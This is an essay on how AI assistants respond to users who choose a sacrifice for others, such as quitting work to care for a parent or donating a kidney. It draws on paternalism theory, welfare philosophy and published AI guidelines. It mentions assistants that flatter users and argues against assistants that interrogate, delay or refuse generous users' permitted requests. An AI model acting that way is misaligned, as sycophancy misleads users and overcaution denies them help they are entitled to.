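In *Position* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible mode designed and tested for long-term well-being, which users would choose for themselves. Developers often train language models by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind those people prefer. This works well for computer code, which people can judge at once. But when a user asks about a marriage or a career, the answer they like most may not be the one that serves them best. The proposal relies partly on experiments with models that flatter their users.

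They propose three principles for developers. The first is to change the training objective to reward later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress toward the user's goals. The second is to let users choose the assistant's role: a concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks it through with them, and a coach challenges them. The third is to avoid paternalism by having the assistant explain any pushback briefly and letting the user overrule it.

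Developers would also have to make three choices that they now leave to training defaults. They would have to decide whether to judge success at the end of an answer or weeks later. They would also have to decide whose interests count, because an assistant that satisfies its user may harm other people. Finally, they would have to decide how far the assistant should guide the user, which depends on its role. If Ruth asked for a coach, the assistant might tell her that leaving work this month conflicts with her stated plan to pay off her mortgage, but it would still write the resignation letter if she told it to.

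Anderson and colleagues therefore argue for speaking up but against overriding the user. Paternalism, as Dworkin defines it, requires interfering without consent, so a coach that Ruth has chosen and can switch off hardly qualifies. Anderson and colleagues admit that an opt-in design doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface layout can still steer people, and they want providers to audit these too. Their comparison to a parent who refuses a child's constant requests for candy fits the proposal badly, because a parent can override the child by locking the cupboard. Their other examples, therapists and mentors, are closer to what they propose.

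Suppose a developer followed up with thousands of users and rewarded the model when they reported satisfaction and little regret. If kidney donors were slightly less satisfied six weeks after surgery, the model would learn to discourage donation, and those reports wouldn't include the recipients' gains. Anderson and colleagues propose constraints against harming others, but such constraints don't reward helping them. They also cite research linking attention to others with higher well-being, so this training objective needn't make users selfish in general. But a self-sacrifice leaves the giver worse off, so even a perfectly accurate measure of the giver's welfare would count it as a failure. A coach that questions Ruth in light of her own stated goals avoids this problem, as long as it accepts that her father's comfort can be one of them.

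### Generosity, women and carers

All these arguments may imply that people whom almost everyone admires act wrongly. If people owe it to themselves not to accept serious harm, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others seems to do wrong. Philosophers call this the Wrongness Problem. Kant partly accepted the result, writing that a man's duty to himself greatly weakens our esteem for him when he risks his life to save people from a shipwreck. The philosopher Jack Meiland used a duty to oneself to explain why nobody has to dive into dangerous water to save others, then noticed that this duty also seemed to forbid heroism.

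The criticism would also fall unevenly. Women do most of the world's unpaid care, and Hill's best-known example of servility is a wife. An assistant trained to look for servility would probably question Ruth's resignation more closely than a man's decision to leave the same job to start a business, even though he might lose more. If a woman's family has always told her that she doesn't know her own mind, the assistant's questions would repeat that message.

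Defenders can reply that Hill, Hampton and Khader don't object to large sacrifices as such. Hill asks whether the giver understands that she has equal rights, Hampton whether the project is her own, and Khader whether she would choose differently if she had better options. The soldier and Maya can pass all three tests. Muñoz's version of duties to oneself also allows for heroes, because they can release themselves from those duties.

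An assistant doesn't spare carers by staying silent either, because Ruth will lose her salary and pension contributions whether or not it mentions them. If nobody has ever asked her brother to help, a good adviser would bring that up too. The assistant should raise the same points with a son who was leaving work, and it should ask the man starting a business what he will live on if it fails. These questions are about money and other people's share of the work, so the assistant can ask them without suggesting that anything is wrong with Ruth.

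This reply is a convincing defense of speaking up, since Ruth can answer a question in one sentence and carry on. It is a much weaker defense of declining to help her or overriding her decision. To do either on grounds of self-respect, an assistant would have to conclude from a conversation that her devotion was servile. If the assistant were wrong, it would have obstructed a decision that was hers to make, and her father might lose the person he wanted to look after him.

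## The middle position: help once the choice has been checked

Supporters of the middle position apply soft paternalism to software. They would let an assistant question a sacrifice, and sometimes delay it, but only to find out whether the user has really chosen it. They model this on Mill's example of the man on the damaged bridge.

### The unsafe bridge

Mill thinks that if there is no time to warn the man, a bystander can seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

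Mill allowed this only when the harm is certain. If the bridge is only dangerous, he thought, the man alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not hold him back. Maya will certainly lose a kidney, but she knows that and wants to give it. Complications from the surgery are only a danger, so Mill would let an assistant describe them to her but go no further.

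Feinberg turned the example into a general principle that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or for just long enough to find out whether it is. But even a short check can harm someone else. If the man is crossing to help a child in trouble on the far bank, stopping him makes the child wait longer. Checking a sacrifice can also delay help, because somebody may be waiting for the kidney or the money.

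Feinberg also imagined a patient who asks his doctor for a drug that the doctor says will harm him. If the patient wrongly insists that the drug is harmless, he doesn't know what he is choosing, and the doctor may refuse. If he says he knows about the harm but thinks the pleasure is worth it, Feinberg would let him have the drug. An assistant that objects to Daniel's offer should make the same distinction when he replies. It should correct him if he says that the whole estate is worth only $200,000, so he is giving up nothing, but it has nothing to correct if he says that his sister needs the money more than he does.

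### What to check, and how carefully

A choice passes the soft paternalist's check if it is informed, competent, free and settled. An informed user knows the facts that would matter to them, but need not know every fact. Doctors test competence more strictly as the risks rise. A choice is settled if the user would still make it after a night's sleep.

These conditions call for different remedies. If Ruth doesn't know that her employer offers unpaid leave, the assistant can tell her in one sentence. If Daniel decided to give up half his share an hour after the funeral, he needs time more than information. Neither information nor time would help a woman whose brother has threatened her.

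Nobody would use an assistant that ran all these checks before buying a birthday card. Feinberg adjusted the standard to the choice: the riskier and less reversible the conduct, the more voluntary it has to be before others should stand aside. A rough formula shows why this makes sense. The average loss that a check prevents is

p × q × L × (1 − r)

where p is the probability that the choice fails one of the conditions, q is the probability that the check reveals the failure and leads the user to change course, L is the amount at stake, and r is the share of it that the user could get back later.

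Suppose that one request in a hundred fails a condition and that asking a question catches half of those failures. For a $20 gift, the question saves 10 cents on average, which isn't worth the user's time. For an irreversible $40,000 transfer, it saves $200. If the bank could recover 90 percent of the money, the average saving would drop to $20. A night's delay inconveniences the user and the recipient more than a question does, so it requires higher stakes or clearer grounds for doubt.

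The formula counts a loss only when the choice fails a condition. If Elena has met her friend, seen the hospital bill and decided to pay it, the formula doesn't count the $40,000, however much she will miss it, but a hard paternalist would.

### What the user would have chosen

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) sets a stricter test in its formal model of what an AI system must do to benefit someone. In one example, two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them wants to go uptown. Absorbed in the conversation, he steps onto the downtown train. His friend pulls him off, and he is annoyed until she explains.

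London and Heidari think paternalism toward a competent adult is justified only if it meets four conditions, and the friend meets all of them:

- She knows what he would choose if he were well informed and thinking carefully, given his own goals and values.
- He is ignorant of a fact that would lead him to choose it.
- She can't tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
- The means are proportionate. She would have gone too far if she had stopped the whole train or injured him.

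London and Heidari expect such cases to be relatively rare, and they should be rarer still in a conversation with an assistant, because an assistant that knows something Ruth doesn't can tell her. The third condition matters more when an agent acts while its user is out of reach. Suppose Daniel has boarded a flight, and his agent discovers that the account number on the settlement form isn't his sister's. It knows he wants her to have the money, it can't reach him, and holding the payment until he lands would do little harm. It may hold the payment for the same reason the woman may pull her friend off the train.

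The first condition refers to the person's own values, and London and Heidari's way of representing them suits decisions like Ruth's. They give each way of living a list of scores, one for each thing the person cares about. One life beats another only if it scores at least as high on everything and higher on something. Ruth does better on income and career if she stays at work, and better on time with her father if she leaves, so neither life beats the other. London and Heidari regard the choice between such lives as the person's own to make. But if her father needs her for only three months, taking leave might give her just as much time with him and a job to return to. That option would beat resigning, so an assistant should mention it.

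The requirement to know what someone would choose is hard to meet. The woman on the platform knows where her friend is going, but an assistant that predicts Ruth's considered choice from the regrets of similar people has much weaker evidence, even if the prediction is usually right. It therefore matters what developers tell their models to do with such predictions.

### What developers tell their models

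Claude's constitution (Askell et al., January 2026) asks the assistant to attend to both the user's autonomy and their well-being. Autonomy includes the user's right to "make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way the assistant thinks is wrong, the assistant can voice its concerns but should try the programmer's way. Well-being includes the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and the assistant should care about it "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Relying on the assistant is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but a user who has said she wants to improve her skills may need a different kind of help.

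They also address choices that are bad for the user. The assistant should respect people's right to make their own choices, "even if this potentially means harming themselves or their interests". It can express concern about a dangerous but legal activity or a risky venture, but the decision belongs to the user. They suggest testing a response by imagining two newspaper reporters, one looking for harm done by AI assistants and the other for preachy or paternalistic assistants. The first might write about an assistant that sent Elena's savings to a swindler without raising any concern, and the second about one that wouldn't help Maya until she had defended her motives.

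OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists its five core values as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

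The passage closest to soft paternalism appears in Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, where OpenAI warns against two failures. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. The model may raise these points and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

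So if the model predicts that Daniel will regret his offer, it has a reason to ask him about it, but not to act as if he had already changed his mind. This applies Feinberg's rule to a machine that may be very good at predicting what people will regret. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position more bluntly, saying the AI should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

Neither company's guidance on autonomy and reflection covers users who want to give up their own good for someone else. In Askell and colleagues' examples of risky choices, the person may simply want excitement or profit. OpenAI's examples are an angry email that the user might regret and a choice that seems harder now but "better serves their deeper commitments". The second could describe Ruth, but it could equally describe a student who stays in to study. These passages don't explain whether the recipient's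 gain should count, or what caring about a user's long-term flourishing requires when the user has calmly decided to give some of it up. Askell and colleagues also hope that people will leave a conversation "feeling better off", but Ruth may make the right decision and feel awful about it.

Askell and colleagues list fourteen values that may conflict, including self-determination, individual well-being and protection from harm. They say the list is in no particular order, so a model can't settle the matter by looking up which value comes first. They chose not to rank the values because they prefer good judgment to strict rules in most situations. The drawback is that a user like Daniel can't tell from the list how much resistance to expect.

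### Easy examples and individualist values

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In the angry email example, almost everyone agrees that the person should wait before sending it, whether they care most about the person's autonomy, career or friendships. Daniel's offer would be a much better example if he were calm, had known the figures for a month and still wanted his sister to have the money. Different values would then support different answers, and OpenAI would have to show whether the model should send the offer after one objection, after several or not at all.

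Better examples wouldn't guarantee better behavior. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. An assistant can therefore be more insistent or more compliant than its developer intended.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who now works at Anthropic, makes a different criticism in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*. He calls Claude's constitution aggressively "WEIRD", an acronym social scientists use for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. He argues that the constitution treats the autonomous, rational individual as the basic unit of moral concern, whereas many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony first. He credits Anthropic with admitting that its framework is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

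This criticism is only partly convincing when applied to sacrifice. A rule that lets individuals decide doesn't require them to consider only their own interests. Ruth can use her autonomy to put her father first, and an assistant that respects it will help her do so. The criticism is stronger against the way an assistant may check her choice. If she says that in her family the eldest daughter looks after the parents, an assistant with individualist assumptions may think she is being pressured. But she may be describing a duty she accepts, just as another person might describe a promise.

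Some users also don't see such a decision as theirs alone. Ruth may think "What do *you* want?" is the wrong question, and an assistant would get a more useful answer by asking what she and her family have agreed. It can do this without letting her relatives decide for her. It should still check whether she is acting on an obligation she endorses or responding to a threat, without assuming that everyone who mentions duty has been bullied.

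### Do generous people get more questions?

An assistant can apply a reasonable check mainly to generous people. Suppose Ruth asks for help with a letter telling her employer that she is leaving work for two years to care for her father, and the assistant asks whether she has thought about her pension. If she had said she was leaving to sail around the world, it might have started on the letter without asking, even though she would lose the same salary and pension contributions.

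Defenders of checking can reply that the assistant should scrutinize a choice according to its stakes, not its motive. It should tell both versions of Ruth about the pension and say nothing to a man who gives a colleague $20. This reply is right, but it depends on how the assistant measures the stakes. If it measures how much worse off the user will be overall, generous choices will tend to look more serious than self-interested ones, because the sailor at least gets two years of sailing in return for her salary. The assistant should instead ask what the user would lose if the choice turned out to be uninformed or not really theirs, which for both versions of Ruth is her job.

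The assistant should also consider how likely the user is to be mistaken, which sometimes means asking more questions about a self-interested choice than about a sacrifice. If a man puts $40,000 into a cryptocurrency because he expects to double it, the choice fails by his own standards if he is wrong about the market. A woman who gives her niece $40,000 for college knows she will be $40,000 poorer. She could still be mistaken about the college or about what she can afford, but she isn't counting on a profit.

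Someone may have pressured the aunt, since her niece gains from the gift. But the person who sold the man his cryptocurrency also gained. An assistant has grounds to ask about pressure whenever someone who stands to benefit, whether a relative or a salesman, has been in touch with the user.

A developer could test a model for this bias with pairs of requests that match in the amount of money, the chance of getting it back and the contact with an interested party, and differ only in who is supposed to benefit. If the model asked the givers more questions than the buyers, or refused them more often, it would be reacting to their generosity.

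### Ruth's resignation

Ruth asks an assistant for a resignation letter and mentions that she is leaving to care for her father. A draft doesn't commit her to anything, so the assistant can write it right away and put its questions below it. If it waited for her answers first, it would make her justify herself to get help that can't yet hurt her.

Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message, since an assistant's response works more like a policy than a single decision. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people who ask for such a letter have never heard of family leave. In the United States, the Family and Medical Leave Act gives many employees up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave to care for a seriously ill parent. A sentence about it could help some of those 50 keep their jobs and would take the other 950 only a few seconds to read, whereas refusing to write the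 letter would burden all 1,000.

The assistant can limit itself to the questions most likely to matter, which are listed here with answers that would change its help and answers that would not.

| Question | Answer that changes the help | Answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Have you asked about leave? | "I didn't know I could." The assistant explains the options and offers to draft a request for leave. | "They only give twelve weeks, and he'll need me for years." |
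| Have you worked out the cost? | "Only the salary." The assistant adds the pension and health insurance. | "Yes, and I can live on my savings." |
| When did you decide? | "Last night, after he fell." The assistant suggests keeping the letter until Monday. | "In the spring." |
| Could anyone share the care? | "I've never asked my brother." The assistant offers to help her write to him. | "He would, but I want to do this myself." |

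The assistant may need to help her calculate the cost. If she stays away for two years, she gives up $120,000 in salary. If her employer also pays 5 percent of her salary into a pension, she loses another $6,000, which could have grown to about $16,000 over twenty years at 5 percent a year. The assistant should also tell her that she may find it hard to get a similar job afterward, without claiming to know how likely that is.

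Suppose Ruth answers that she would rather keep working, but the only local nursing home has no beds. The assistant can't solve that problem by questioning her decision. London and Heidari see accepting a hardship as an expression of a person's idea of a good life if she was free to do otherwise. If she had no acceptable alternative, they see her situation as a wrong that someone should put right. If Ruth has no acceptable alternative, the assistant should look for one, such as a day center or paid help at home. If it finds none, she still has to decide what to do and still needs the letter.

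Nothing Ruth has said gives the assistant a reason to doubt her capacity, so it shouldn't test her capacity. If she mentions that her brother has threatened to cut her off unless she resigns, the assistant should talk to her about that before it edits the letter. Otherwise it should ask only questions whose answers could change what it does next. It shouldn't ask "Are you sure?" once she has said that she decided in the spring. Nor should it ask her to explain why her father matters more than her career, because the decision to send the letter is hers whatever she answers.

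The assistant should also avoid repeating the same checks in every conversation. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new guidance covers how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. If Ruth discussed the plan in March and returns to it in June, the assistant has good evidence that her choice is settled and doesn't need to ask about the pension again.

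The assistant should mention relevant new facts even after it has stopped asking questions. Suppose Ruth has answered everything, and the assistant then notices that her last day is June 28 and that her contract pays a bonus if she is still employed on June 30. It should tell her, because she would probably want to know and can easily change the date. If she replies that her father comes home from the hospital on the 29th and she wants to be there, the assistant should leave the date as it is.

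## Is a chosen sacrifice a loss, a mistake or neither?

An assistant that has checked Ruth's choice and found nothing wrong with it may still expect her to be worse off, and treat that as a reason to keep objecting. But one popular theory of welfare implies that whatever a well-informed person does willingly is best for her, and so that Ruth can't be worse off.

### If welfare is getting what one wants

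According to the desire theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. One merit of the theory is that it does not imply that a woman who loves cycling would be better off at the opera. Because people often want things out of ignorance, many defenders of the theory count only what someone would want if she had all the relevant information vividly in mind.

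Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that this theory makes self-sacrifice impossible. A self-sacrifice has to be voluntary and informed. If Maya gives a kidney voluntarily, giving it is what she most wants to do. If she is also fully informed, the theory implies that no other option would have been better for her, so she has sacrificed nothing.

This conclusion is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade with one who pushes someone else onto it. Both do what they most want, so if that were enough to make an act selfish, they would be equally selfish. The conclusion would also settle the dispute about assistants too easily, because Maya would have no loss for anyone to protect her from, and an assistant could tell her that the surgery was good for her.

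Overvold uses "want" broadly enough to include every motive, even a sense of duty. Someone who rejects this usage can say that Ruth would much rather stay at work and is leaving only because she believes she ought to. Heathwood thinks this reply may succeed, but he doesn't want to rely on it because philosophers disagree about whether beliefs can motivate people without desires.

Overvold's own solution is to count a desire toward a person's welfare only if it is for something that logically couldn't happen unless that person existed at the time. Daniel's sister could keep her house even if there were no Daniel, so his desire that she keep it doesn't count, but his desire to retire at sixty does. He can therefore want one option most even though another would be better for him. Heathwood objects that this restriction excludes too many desires. If a fan most wants her team to win tonight and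 it does, her evening has gone well in at least that respect, even though the team could have won without her.

Heathwood would keep all the desires and change how the theory uses them. The theory Overvold criticizes ranks a person's possible lives by which she prefers now. Heathwood ranks them by how well each would satisfy the desires she would have while living it. The two rankings can differ. He imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one she lives in luxury and enjoys it, while everyone else is miserable. In the other she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she doesn't care that they do. She knows the first life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the second.

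The same reasoning applies to a single evening in another of Heathwood's examples, where Alice badly wants to go to a disco but decides to volunteer at a soup kitchen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the soup kitchen her desire to be there has a strength of 6 and her desire to be dancing has a strength of 5. She satisfies the first and frustrates the second, for a balance of +1. At the disco, the music would have raised her desire to dance to 9, and her desire to be at the soup kitchen would have faded to 2, for a balance of +7. So she gives up a better evening, although she wants to be where she is. Heathwood doubts that she has sacrificed anything if her desires wouldn't have changed and she would have spent the night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen.

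On this theory, an assistant can't work out Ruth's loss from her preference for leaving her job. It would have to know what she would come to want while caring for her father, and what she would have wanted if she had stayed. Even an accurate prediction that Ruth will be worse off wouldn't show that she has overlooked anything, since the Samaritan made the same prediction about herself.

In *Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (2009), the philosopher Connie Rosati questions Overvold and Heathwood's assumption that a self-sacrifice must leave the giver worse off overall. She thinks the same act can be both a sacrifice and good for the person who makes it. Ruth, for example, may be glad for the rest of her life that she was with her father, and better off on balance, but most people would still say that she sacrificed her career. In Heathwood's narrower sense, she wouldn't have made a self-sacrifice.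 An assistant should tell her about the lost pension contributions in either case, because even a loss that something else outweighs may be avoidable.

In *Respect for autonomy*, the psychiatrist Kious (2016) rejects the idea that autonomous people determine what is best for them through their own desires and goals. He considers a woman who decides not to take insulin for her diabetes. Forcing it on her would be wrong, but Kious thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that insulin therefore isn't in her interest. He argues that autonomous people can be mistaken about their own good, even when it seems to depend only on their aims.

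If Kious is right, an assistant can believe that donating is worse for Maya and still have no right to prevent it. It can also be honest with her, because it can respect her choice without pretending that whatever she chooses must be good for her. Feinberg's argument for deference never relied on that claim.

### Sympathy and commitment

Economists have their own version of Overvold's problem. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) describes an approach it calls "definitional egoism". In this approach, anyone who picks one thing over another "reveals" a preference for it, and the economist assigns a higher utility to whatever the person prefers. As long as her choices are consistent, she will appear to maximize her own utility, even if she is "a raving altruist".

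Sen thinks a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's welfare may be only one. A blog post, *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), quotes his complaint that economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done and actual behavior. He says someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

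Sen distinguishes two ways in which concern for other people can affect a choice. In sympathy, another person's condition affects one's own welfare, as when knowing about torture makes someone feel sick. In commitment, a person acts for a reason that doesn't depend on her own welfare. Sen first defines commitment as choosing an act that one believes will leave one worse off than an available alternative. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) explains that Sen then widens the definition to include acts that happen to be best for the person, as long as that isn't why she chose them. To find out whether it was, Sen asks if she would have done the same had she expected it to leave her worse off.

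Commitment depends on a person's reason for giving, but self-sacrifice in the narrow sense also requires that she lose by it. Peacock points out that a committed person may expect her choice to raise her welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. So an assistant can know why Maya wants to donate without knowing whether she will be worse off.

### Two ways to miscount a gift

A simple formula shows what goes wrong when an assistant treats choice and welfare as the same thing. Suppose a woman decides whether to give by calculating

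choice value = S + 0.5 × O

where S is the effect on herself, including any pleasure she takes in helping, and O is the effect on others. The 0.5 means that she counts other people's good half as much as her own. Keeping what she has scores 0, so she gives whenever the total is positive. If giving has S = −10 and O = +30, its choice value is −10 + 15 = +5, and she gives. The table compares this gift with three other options.

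| Option | S | O | Choice value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gift | −10 | +30 | +5 |
| A vacation for herself | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| The same gift, if it helps less than she thinks | −10 | +18 | −1 |
| The same gift, made more cheaply | −6 | +30 | +9 |

An assistant that infers her welfare from her choices records a gain of 5 from the gift, so it doesn't recognize the gift as a sacrifice. It records the same gain from the vacation, although the vacation leaves her better off and the gift leaves her worse off. If she made five such gifts, it would record a gain of 25 when she had lost 50. It might never ask whether she could still pay her rent, because by its count her welfare would keep rising.

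An assistant that tracks only S correctly records that Elena has lost 10, but it then objects as if she hadn't noticed, because it ignores her reason for giving. It would object just as strongly if the gift did a hundred times as much good, and it would never object when she turned down a chance to help someone at a small loss to herself. It also can't tell generosity from fraud. If Elena's friend is real, her gift might have S = −10 and O = +30. If a swindler has invented the friend, S is still −10, but none of the good she intended will happen. The assistant records the same loss in both cases, though Elena most needs someone to check O.

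A better assistant would keep S and O separate and let the giver decide their relative weight. It would look for ways to reduce the loss, as in the last row of the table, perhaps by telling Maya about a program that reimburses donors' travel. It would also check how much the gift helps. With a weight of 0.5 and a loss of 10, the woman gives only if others gain more than 20. If they would gain only 18, she would want to know, because she would rather keep what she has. But the weight of 0.5 isn't an estimate of anything, so the assistant has no fact to correct it with. Given the arguments about servility, it has a reason to ask how she came to weigh her own interests as she does, but a large gift doesn't show that she gives them too little weight.

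The formula also separates commitment from the pleasure of giving. Suppose the gift sets her back by 14 and the pleasure of helping gives her back 4, so S = −10. Without the pleasure, the choice value would be −14 + 15 = +1, so she would still give. If the pleasure were worth 16, S would be +2, and she would no longer be making a sacrifice overall. But she would have given without it, so her choice would still be a commitment in Sen's sense, and it would be a mistake to dismiss her as someone who just likes feeling generous.

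Nobody can measure a kidney and a stranger's life on a common scale this precisely. The figures only illustrate that an assistant needs at least two numbers to describe a gift and can learn only one of them from the user's choice.

### Why the best act may be optional

A loss that someone accepts for a good enough reason isn't a mistake, though a reason that good might mean they have no right to refuse. In *Saints and Heroes* (1958), J. O. Urmson criticized philosophers for sorting all acts into the morally required, the forbidden, and the permissible but without particular moral value. He thought this left out some of the most admirable things people do. One of his examples is a doctor who volunteers to help in a plague-stricken city. The doctor may say afterward that he only did his duty, but nobody could have told him beforehand that he had to go.

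Such acts are supererogatory. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz asks why an act that is so good isn't obligatory. If we count everyone equally, the gift in the formula produces −10 + 30 = +20, while keeping the money produces 0. Morality seems to strongly favor the gift, so it isn't obvious why refusing to give is permissible.

Some philosophers conclude that it isn't permissible. Fritts and Miller (2020) argue in *Must we be perfect?* against supererogation and for moral perfectionism, the view that people must always do what is morally best. On this view, Maya has to donate if donating is best, even if she would rather not.

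Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons (2010) argue that morality can favor an act without requiring it. They think a moral reason can make an act admirable without making it wrong to do something else. If a man takes soup to a lonely neighbor, the neighbor's loneliness makes his visit a good deed, but it doesn't mean that everyone else on the street did wrong by staying home.

Douglas Portmore thinks the giver's own interests explain why she may refuse. A reason can require an act, or it can justify not doing what other reasons would otherwise require. The pain and risk of surgery don't morally require Maya to keep her kidney, but they are serious enough to justify keeping it. Both options are therefore permissible, and donating is morally better. Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and conditional obligation*, likewise attribute supererogation to a conflict between requiring and justifying reasons.

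In work with Nathaniel Baron-Schmitt, however, Muñoz argues that a conflict between moral reasons to make a sacrifice and non-moral reasons to put oneself first can't explain supererogation. He thinks people also have prerogatives, which permit them to do something without giving them any reason to do it. He derives these from the duties to oneself that a person can waive. If surgery became as quick and safe as a haircut, Maya would have almost no interest in avoiding it, and she would lose most of the justification that Portmore's account gives her for refusing. Muñoz could still say that she may refuse because the kidney is hers.

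Archer (2016), in *Supererogation, Sacrifice*, denies that going beyond one's duty always involves a sacrifice. If Ruth's neighbor loves driving and offers to take her father to the hospital every week, he may lose nothing, yet his offer seems to go beyond his duty. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a user owes somebody a favor just because the favor would be easy to do.

### Can a sacrifice be too large or too frequent?

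Suppose Daniel gives up something worth 10 to him so that his sister can have something worth 6 to her. Total welfare falls by 4, so a utilitarian, who thinks people should produce the most welfare overall, has to say that he acted wrongly. Michael Slote pointed out that this conflicts with common sense. We think a person may accept a large loss to give someone else a smaller benefit, but may not impose a large loss on someone else to get a smaller benefit himself. Philosophers call this the self-other asymmetry.

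Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, agrees that the asymmetry exists and that traditional versions of utilitarianism are inconsistent with it, though he doesn't think this is a deep fault in the spirit of the theory. If he and Slote are right, the fact that Daniel loses more than his sister gains doesn't show that he has acted wrongly. But Daniel may not have realized that he loses more, so the assistant should tell him. If he still wants her to have the money, he is counting her good for more than his own, which the asymmetry allows, rather than making an arithmetical error.

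Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) raises a different worry about people who are always as morally good as they can be. Someone who spends every spare hour feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. Wolf is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints of this kind, because such a life leaves little room for the interests and talents that make people worth knowing. She thinks moral goodness is only one of the things that make a life good for the person living it, and she doesn't accuse the saint of immorality.

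Wolf's argument is about whole lives, so it hardly applies to Maya, who can donate in the spring and be playing the oboe again by summer. It fits Ruth better, since caring for her father could fill most of her waking hours for years. An assistant might ask what she would like to keep doing for herself, and help her find someone to sit with him on Thursday evenings. Wolf's argument also counts against designing an assistant that responds to every purchase of concert tickets by suggesting what the money could do for the hungry.

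Smilansky (2021), in *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, challenges common-sense attitudes toward typical cases of self-sacrifice, including giving one's life for others. Even if those attitudes are mistaken about giving up one's life, giving up a kidney or $100,000 is different, because the donor usually survives to pursue everything else she values. When a user talks about dying for others, an assistant already has a stronger reason to resist, since the user, like Tom, may be suicidal.

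### When the same sacrifice could do more good

In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), Joe Horton describes a building about to collapse on two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child or save both, but either rescue will crush his arms. It seems that he may do nothing, because the injury would be terrible. It also seems wrong to save only one child, because he could save the other as well without further injury. But if doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, then a bystander who isn't going to save both apparently ought to let both children die.

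Horton avoids that absurd conclusion by arguing that whether the bystander may do nothing depends on what he is willing to give up. If he is willing to lose his arms to save one child, he has to save both. Muñoz argues instead that whether an act is right depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Saving one child compares badly with saving both, since the bystander loses his arms either way, while doing nothing spares them. Saving one child can therefore be wrong and still be better than doing nothing. On Muñoz and Pummer's account of conditional duties, if the bystander isn't going to save both, we should set that option aside and compare the other two. Saving one child then goes beyond his duty.

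Maya may face a version of this choice. Suppose she plans to give her kidney to a patient on one hospital's waiting list. Some transplant programs can use a stranger's kidney to start a chain. The first recipient has a relative who was willing to donate but didn't match, so the relative gives a kidney to another patient, whose relative may do the same. Maya would undergo the same operation, but several people might get kidneys instead of one. An assistant should tell her about this, because she wants to help a stranger and would probably be glad to help more people.

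Daniel's case is different because he has a reason to favor his sister, whereas Horton's children have equal claims on a bystander who knows neither of them. If his agent tells him that $100,000 would save more lives through a malaria charity, it may be right, but he wants to help his sister rather than do the most good he can with the money. The agent can still look for ways to do more good by Daniel's own standards. For example, he would want to know if settling this month would save his sister $15,000 in legal fees.

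Telling users about a better option can also reduce the good they do. Suppose 100 users are each about to make a gift with O = +30, and an assistant tells them about an equally costly gift with O = +60. Each user who switches adds 30 to the total, and each who gets discouraged and gives nothing subtracts 30. If twenty switch and five give up, the total rises from 3,000 to 3,450. If five switch and twenty give up, it falls to 2,550. A developer could measure which of these happens. A brief note after the help a user asked for seems less likely to discourage her than a lecture before it.

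Whatever the assistant mentions, it should still help with the less effective gift. Refusing to help Maya donate to one patient because she could help three would be like stopping the bystander from saving one child because he wouldn't save both.

In *Rejecting supererogationism*, Tarsney (2019) argues that donors are often rationally required to maximize the good their donations do, even if they think it very likely that this goes beyond duty. Suppose a donor isn't sure whether she is obliged to choose the most effective charity. If she is, choosing it is the only right thing to do. If she isn't, choosing it is still permissible and morally better. So she can't go morally wrong by choosing it, but she might by choosing anything else.

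A donor could reply that avoiding moral error isn't her only concern. If the more effective gift would cost her more, or mean giving up a cause she loves, she has a reason against it that the argument leaves out. If both gifts cost the same and she has no attachment to either charity, Tarsney's conclusion is much easier to accept. A user is also most likely to welcome the assistant's suggestion in those cases.

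### What an assistant may not demand

If a sacrifice is supererogatory (good but not required), an assistant has no grounds for demanding it. Suppose Maya reads about kidney donation and decides against it. An assistant that kept mentioning the waiting list would treat her as if she had failed in a duty. It also shouldn't pressure her subtly, for instance by sounding warm when she leans toward donating and flat when she leans away.

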